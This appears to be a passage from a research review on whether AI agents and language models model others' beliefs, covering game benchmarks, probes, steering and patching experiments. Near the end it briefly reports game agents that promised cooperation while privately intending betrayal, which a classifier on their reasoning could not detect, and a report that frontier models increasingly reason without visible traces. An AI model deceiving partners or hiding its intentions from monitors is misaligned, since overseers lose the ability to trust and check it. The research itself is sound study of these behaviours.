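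*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) used a board game that depends more on what others know. Two teammates, the encoder and the decoder, share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, the encoder receives a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each corresponding keyword, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The decoder and an interceptor both guess the code. The interceptor doesn't know the keywords but sees all earlier hints and codes. The team loses if the decoder fails twice or the interceptor guesses correctly twice, and wins if it survives eight turns.

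A simple program beat the language models at this using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Its encoder picks a hint at random from the 16 words closest to the keyword, and its decoder matches each hint to the closest keyword. Neither represents what anyone believes. Lupu and colleagues then replayed ten games by human teams, replacing the human decoder with different decoders.

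| Decoder, with hints from a human | Games won | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec embeddings | 0% | 2.7 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 16.7% | 6.6 |
| The original human | 40% | 6.9 |

The program plays very well with a partner that associates words as it does but is useless with people, much like the Hanabi agents with their private codes. Ten games is a small sample, and the language models are now old, so the table is better evidence about the embedding rule than about current models' abilities.

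Lupu and colleagues also rebuilt two classic psychology experiments inside the game. In the first, children see a sweet box, learn that it contains pencils, and are then asked what they had thought was inside, or what another child would think. In the game, the interceptor first guesses the keywords. In separate prompts, it learns the true keywords and has to say what it would have guessed before, or what a second interceptor would guess. Most models did well on the lenient scoring, which accepts any answer other than the true keywords. No model exceeded 10% on the strict scoring, which requires the answer to match the model's original guess.

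Neither score cleanly measures belief modelling. A model can pass the lenient version by following the rule "name anything except the truth". The strict version requires the model to reproduce one particular wrong guess, though another interceptor could reasonably guess differently.

The other experiment, which is more revealing, adapts a task in which children describe how a model of three mountains looks from someone else's seat. Here the encoder had to predict the interceptor's guess. Most models expected a correct guess on almost every turn, even the first, when the interceptor has no earlier hints and a 1 in 24 chance. The interceptor actually guessed correctly about 52% of the time. A model that always predicted the true code would therefore be right on about 52% of turns without considering the interceptor's point of view, so the turns that matter are the false-belief trials, on which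 the interceptor gets the code wrong.

*EnactToM* compares agents' answers about what another agent knows with their actions in a simulated household. The agents know different things, can enter different rooms and may send only a few messages. The benchmark includes only tasks that agents could complete when they had all the information, so failures are less likely to come from clumsy movement. These are the average results per attempt for the four models with complete runs.

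| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, all four models answered questions far better than they acted, but on the standard tasks both Gemini models acted better than they answered. The developers generated new tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that current models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. Choosing examples where models' actions failed can widen the gap between answers and actions, so the gap on the hard tasks doesn't show how large it is for these models in general.

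The agents seem to have failed to consider their partners. In a manual check of 40 failures, 37 were breakdowns in coordination, such as an agent telling a partner where an object belonged only after the partner had put it somewhere else. But *EnactToM* is mostly about what partners don't know, not what they wrongly believe. An agent could avoid many of these mistakes with a rule such as "send each fact at once to whoever can enter the room it concerns".

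### Is a rich enough set of rules the same as belief modelling?

The last-seen rule in the two-box game behaves a lot like a belief model. If the tester adds that the rival may also hear about a swap, or infer it from a noise, the rule gets longer and differs less from a belief model. One could object that at some point the rules are a model of the rival's belief, and that the distinction is only verbal. Riemer and colleagues would accept this, since they define theory of mind by what an agent can do.

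Whether the objection holds depends on how the rules fit together. Suppose a rival can learn of a swap in six ways, and the agent faces five kinds of decision that depend on whether the rival knows. An agent with a separate rule for each combination needs 30 rules. An agent that first works out where the rival thinks the food is, then uses that result in every decision, needs only 6 + 5 = 11. Psychologists call this intermediate result an intervening variable. If it tracks the rival's view even when that view is wrong, and the agent acts on it, it meets the definition of belief modelling used here. The agent's choices would be the same whether or not it also thought of the variable as a belief.

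Povinelli and Vonk accept that data could in principle favour such a variable, but they deny that the chimpanzee data do, because an animal that reasons about minds would also need the behaviour rules.

The variable might also not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on such a task to a general ability to detect divergence. A tester can check for this by replacing the rival with a machine that always goes to the box where an old photograph shows the large food. An agent that does as well against the machine as against the rival may be tracking outdated information in general. It would still be modelling the rival's belief, but with a mechanism that also works for photographs.

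The two kinds of agent can behave identically in every situation they have trained on, but they should learn differently. An experimenter could teach both a seventh way for the rival to learn of the swap, such as a bell that rings when the boxes switch, using only one of the five decisions. The agent with the intervening variable should immediately take the bell into account in the other four, whereas the agent with separate rules has to learn to do so for each decision. The two-box game offers only one decision, so this test needs at least one more game, such as one where the learner can give up some reward to warn a partner who may have missed the swap.

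## Can belief modelling be found inside the agent?

If an agent works out where a rival thinks the food is and acts on the result, that result should exist somewhere in its neural network. The network turns each observation into a list of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers to produce an action. A tester can record or change these numbers while the agent plays.

### Reading a belief with a probe

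A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one fact from a network's activations. In the two-box game, the tester freezes the trained agent and records its activations $x$ just before it chooses, over several thousand rounds. Each round gets a label for the box that the rival thinks holds the large food. The probe estimates the probability that this is the left-hand box as

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

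and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The tester then scores the probe on new rounds. A high score can mislead in several ways:

- The probe may be reading the truth. If a tenth of the rounds are swapped, a probe that finds only the location of the large food is right about the rival's belief 90% of the time. It is wrong in every false-belief trial, so the tester should score those trials separately.
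- The probe may be reading the agent's own plan. A learner that plays the two-box game well always picks the box the rival will not choose, so its planned choice gives away the rival's belief even if it follows the screen rule. The tester needs rounds that break this link, such as ones where both players earn more by choosing the same box.
- The probe may be doing the reasoning itself. A powerful classifier could combine the food's location with the screen's position and work out the rival's belief. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, and they can run the same probe on the agent's raw observations for comparison.
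- The information may be there by accident. Even an untrained network with random weights mixes its inputs in so many ways that one mixture may match the rival's belief. Only an improvement over an untrained network of the same design reflects learning.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed the language model Mistral-7B. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor either watches or doesn't. The story was followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would believe it. Each probe read a single attention head, one of the many components that carry information from word to word. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief,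 most did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. A probe that detected only whether the statement was true could not have done this, because it would be wrong about Noor's belief whenever Noor missed the swap.

### Changing a belief and watching the answer

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the representation and check whether the agent then behaves as if it held a different belief. One method, steering, pushes the activations in a direction found with a probe. Another, patching, copies activations from one situation into another.

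Zhu and colleagues steered the most informative attention heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. They tried random directions, the direction for "the character believes this", and a joint direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". The last column shows how often a model was right in both versions of a story.

| Model and direction | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both right |
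|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Character believes this | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Character believes this, but it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Character believes this, but it is false | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, although probes could read that belief. Steering along the joint direction had a large effect. Mistral got many more complete pairs right, whereas DeepSeek mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another, as it would if steering had only made it favour answers that differ from reality. Even Mistral's gain could come from correcting a bias towards answers that match reality, which had been hiding an ability the model already had.

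### How a language model looks up what a character saw

Patching allows more precise predictions. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used it in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* to trace how Llama-3-70B answers questions about short stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. They propose that the model first labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. When it reaches the question, it uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label "second drink", then uses that label to fetch the word "coffee". They call each of these two retrievals a lookback.

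To test this, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first. If those activations hold the label "first drink" rather than a word, the model should answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions. It consistently did so when they copied activations from layers 34 to 52. From layer 56 onwards, copying transferred the finished answer, "tea", in all 80 test cases.

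Another lookback tracks whether one character can see the other. Some stories state this explicitly, and the model should answer "unknown" for a character who cannot. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations at that sentence with those from a story where the character could see the other, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. This worked in layers 10 to 23. Between there and layer 31, they also had to replace the activations at the question, and after layer 31 they had to replace those instead. The model had apparently stored a reference at the sentence about visibility and looked it up later.

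This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because chance would be unlikely to produce the answer "beer" so reliably. It is narrower evidence of belief modelling, because the stories state who can see whom and each object is filled only once, so characters are either informed or ignorant, never mistaken. However, Prakash and colleagues found that the mechanism extends to the set of stories that includes Noor's, where characters can be mistaken.

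Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied contexts that give a belief and a different reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Copying one small slice of activations from another example changed the model's answers about Anna's belief, and changed its answers about reality just as strongly. The slice only stores a colour, but a researcher who tested only the belief questions might conclude that it holds the belief. A separate part, active at the question, selects whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. Changing that part switched the answer between the two colours already in the text.

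An intervention on an agent in the two-box game could mislead in the same way. Suppose the large food is on the left, the rival knows it, and the learner is about to go right. If the tester makes the network represent the rival as expecting the large food on the right, the learner should switch to the left. But it would also switch if the tester had accidentally changed the learner's own record of where the food is. The tester can distinguish these cases by running a round without a rival. A learner whose own record has changed will go right and get the small food, while one whose record is intact will go left.

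### Beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

A mechanism that tracks false beliefs may also track other outdated information. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* tested this, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, with questions about three things: a character who had missed a change, a photograph taken before a change, and a short Python program in which one variable either keeps an old copy of a list or updates with the list.

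Largely the same attention heads mattered for belief stories, photographs and code. The researchers steered 22 of these heads while the model answered questions about beliefs, and measured the shift in its preference between the two answers in logits, the units in which a language model scores possible next words. Directions derived from belief stories shifted the preference by 20.9 logits, those from photographs by 23.2, and those from code by 15.6. Belief directions transferred less well to code, where they had 36% of the effect of code directions.

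Testers cannot conclude that a probe or intervention that works on beliefs is specific to minds unless they have also tried it on photographs. The study covers only two models and three simple story templates, and it does not rule out additional mechanisms that handle only beliefs.

### Language models that play games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed three language models while they played repeated two-choice games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that it doesn't know a secret word. The probes predicted facts such as the opponent's strategy, its hidden card and the secret word. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions.

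Steering had weaker effects. In the two-choice games, pushing a model's activations towards a different opponent strategy moved its choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Results were close to chance for one model in poker and in The Chameleon, where the steering method was cruder.

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of the two-choice games by playing the best reply to the strategy the probe decoded. This shows that information can be present in a model without being used well, but it is weak evidence of an internal belief. A probe on the raw game record decoded the opponent's strategy almost as well, because that strategy is close to a count of past moves, so the models were failing to use information already visible in the record. The probes' other targets were hidden cards, words and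 roles, and the opponents in the two-choice games followed fixed strategies, so no probe in the study decoded what another player believed.

Games also make interventions harder to interpret. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an altered move changes the history that all later moves depend on. A tester who changes one decision and leaves the rest of the record unchanged may miss the main effect, and so has to rerun the game from that point.

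### Written reasoning about beliefs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides a third kind of evidence. But a model may write "she still thinks the food is on the left" and choose for some other reason, just as small models trained on flawed questions gave right answers after meaningless reasoning. Written reasoning may also become less available. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

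An agent's private reasoning can also leave out its intentions. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) examined agents that promised to cooperate but sometimes intended to betray the other player. Their activations differed with their intentions, but a classifier that counted words and word pairs in their private reasoning predicted betrayal no better than chance. It scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.65. Counting words is a crude way to read, so a careful human reader might have done better.

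Even accurate written beliefs may help for unclear reasons. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a program estimate every player's role in nine-player Werewolf and add the estimates to the agents' instructions. Across 200 matched pairs of games, the village side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%. The agents' actions matched the recommendations based on the estimates only about 21% of the time, and the village gained more when only the werewolves received estimates than when only the village side did. Gao and colleagues conclude that the cause of the improvement is unresolved.

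Other agents do respond to written beliefs. In *TriEx* (2026), researchers changed one stated belief about an opponent and kept the rest of the situation the same, and the agents' choices shifted in a consistent direction. This method intervenes on text instead of activations, and it is a better test than judging whether the agents' reasoning sounds plausible. However, the beliefs included how aggressive an opponent was, not what that opponent believed.

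### Predicting agents without playing

Researchers can also train a network to predict what others believe. The best-known example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, a second summarises the current episode, and a third uses both to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet was trained on the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents that could see only part of a small grid world. It learned to predict how they would act on false beliefs, and a version with extra training could also predict the beliefs themselves.

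But ToMnet was an observer that saw the whole grid, took no actions and earned no reward for winning. Each agent it watched was alone in its grid. Its success shows that a network can learn to predict what mistaken agents will do when trained to do so. This leaves open whether a player would learn the same skill because it helps to win.

Such predictions can affect an agent's play only if they feed into its policy. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) built agents with learned models of other players' beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. These agents outperformed agents of equal capacity without such models, and higher-order models did better than lower-order ones. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network that predicts an Overcooked partner's intentions,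 such as fetching an onion, so that the agent can adapt its strategy. In agents like these, a tester knows where the prediction is and can replace it with a false one, much as Petran and Edelkamp blanked out their agent's map of the opponent's destinations. A change in play would show that the agent uses the prediction, but the test can't show that reward alone can produce one, because the designers trained the predictor separately or gave it its own training target.

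### Agents trained by reward alone

Most of the evidence from inside networks comes from language models answering questions about stories, and the language models that played games had not been trained on them. Very little comes from agents that learned a social game by reinforcement learning. Three studies come closest to that case.

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. A probe applied to one agent's activations predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. The same probe did worse on the raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to read. But accuracy was above chance from the first step, so part of it probably reflects where the agents started.

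Matiisen and colleagues' first attempt shows why a probe needs controls. With ordinary training, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, the third agent went to its favourite in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could appear to read its goal from any agent's activations by always giving the same answer. When the researchers paired that agent with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes if the agent's favourite was free, but in only 2–5% if it wasn't. They removed the favourites by shuffling the agents' order in training, and the 50–70% result comes from agents trained this way.

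The soup-making agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues provide better evidence that a representation forms during play. Probes on an agent's memory could not predict how fast its partner was at each task at the start of a game, but they became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers swapped a partner's strengths halfway through, the agent gave it the other task, and the agent's memory came to resemble its memory in games with that kind of partner from the start. Copying the memory from one game into another could show whether the agent relies on it, but Mon-Williams and colleagues leave that to future work.

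The third study, *IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026), trained an agent to play the card game Indian Rummy, first by imitating a scripted player and then by reinforcement learning against weaker scripted players. A probe found information inside the agent about the opponent's hidden hand, which the agent had to infer from the cards the opponent publicly drew and discarded. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that a network trained only to predict records of poker games similarly contained information about the strength of hands.

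The probes in these three studies found representations of a goal, a skill and a hand of cards. None of the studies looked for a belief that could be false, and none changed a representation to see whether the agent would act differently.
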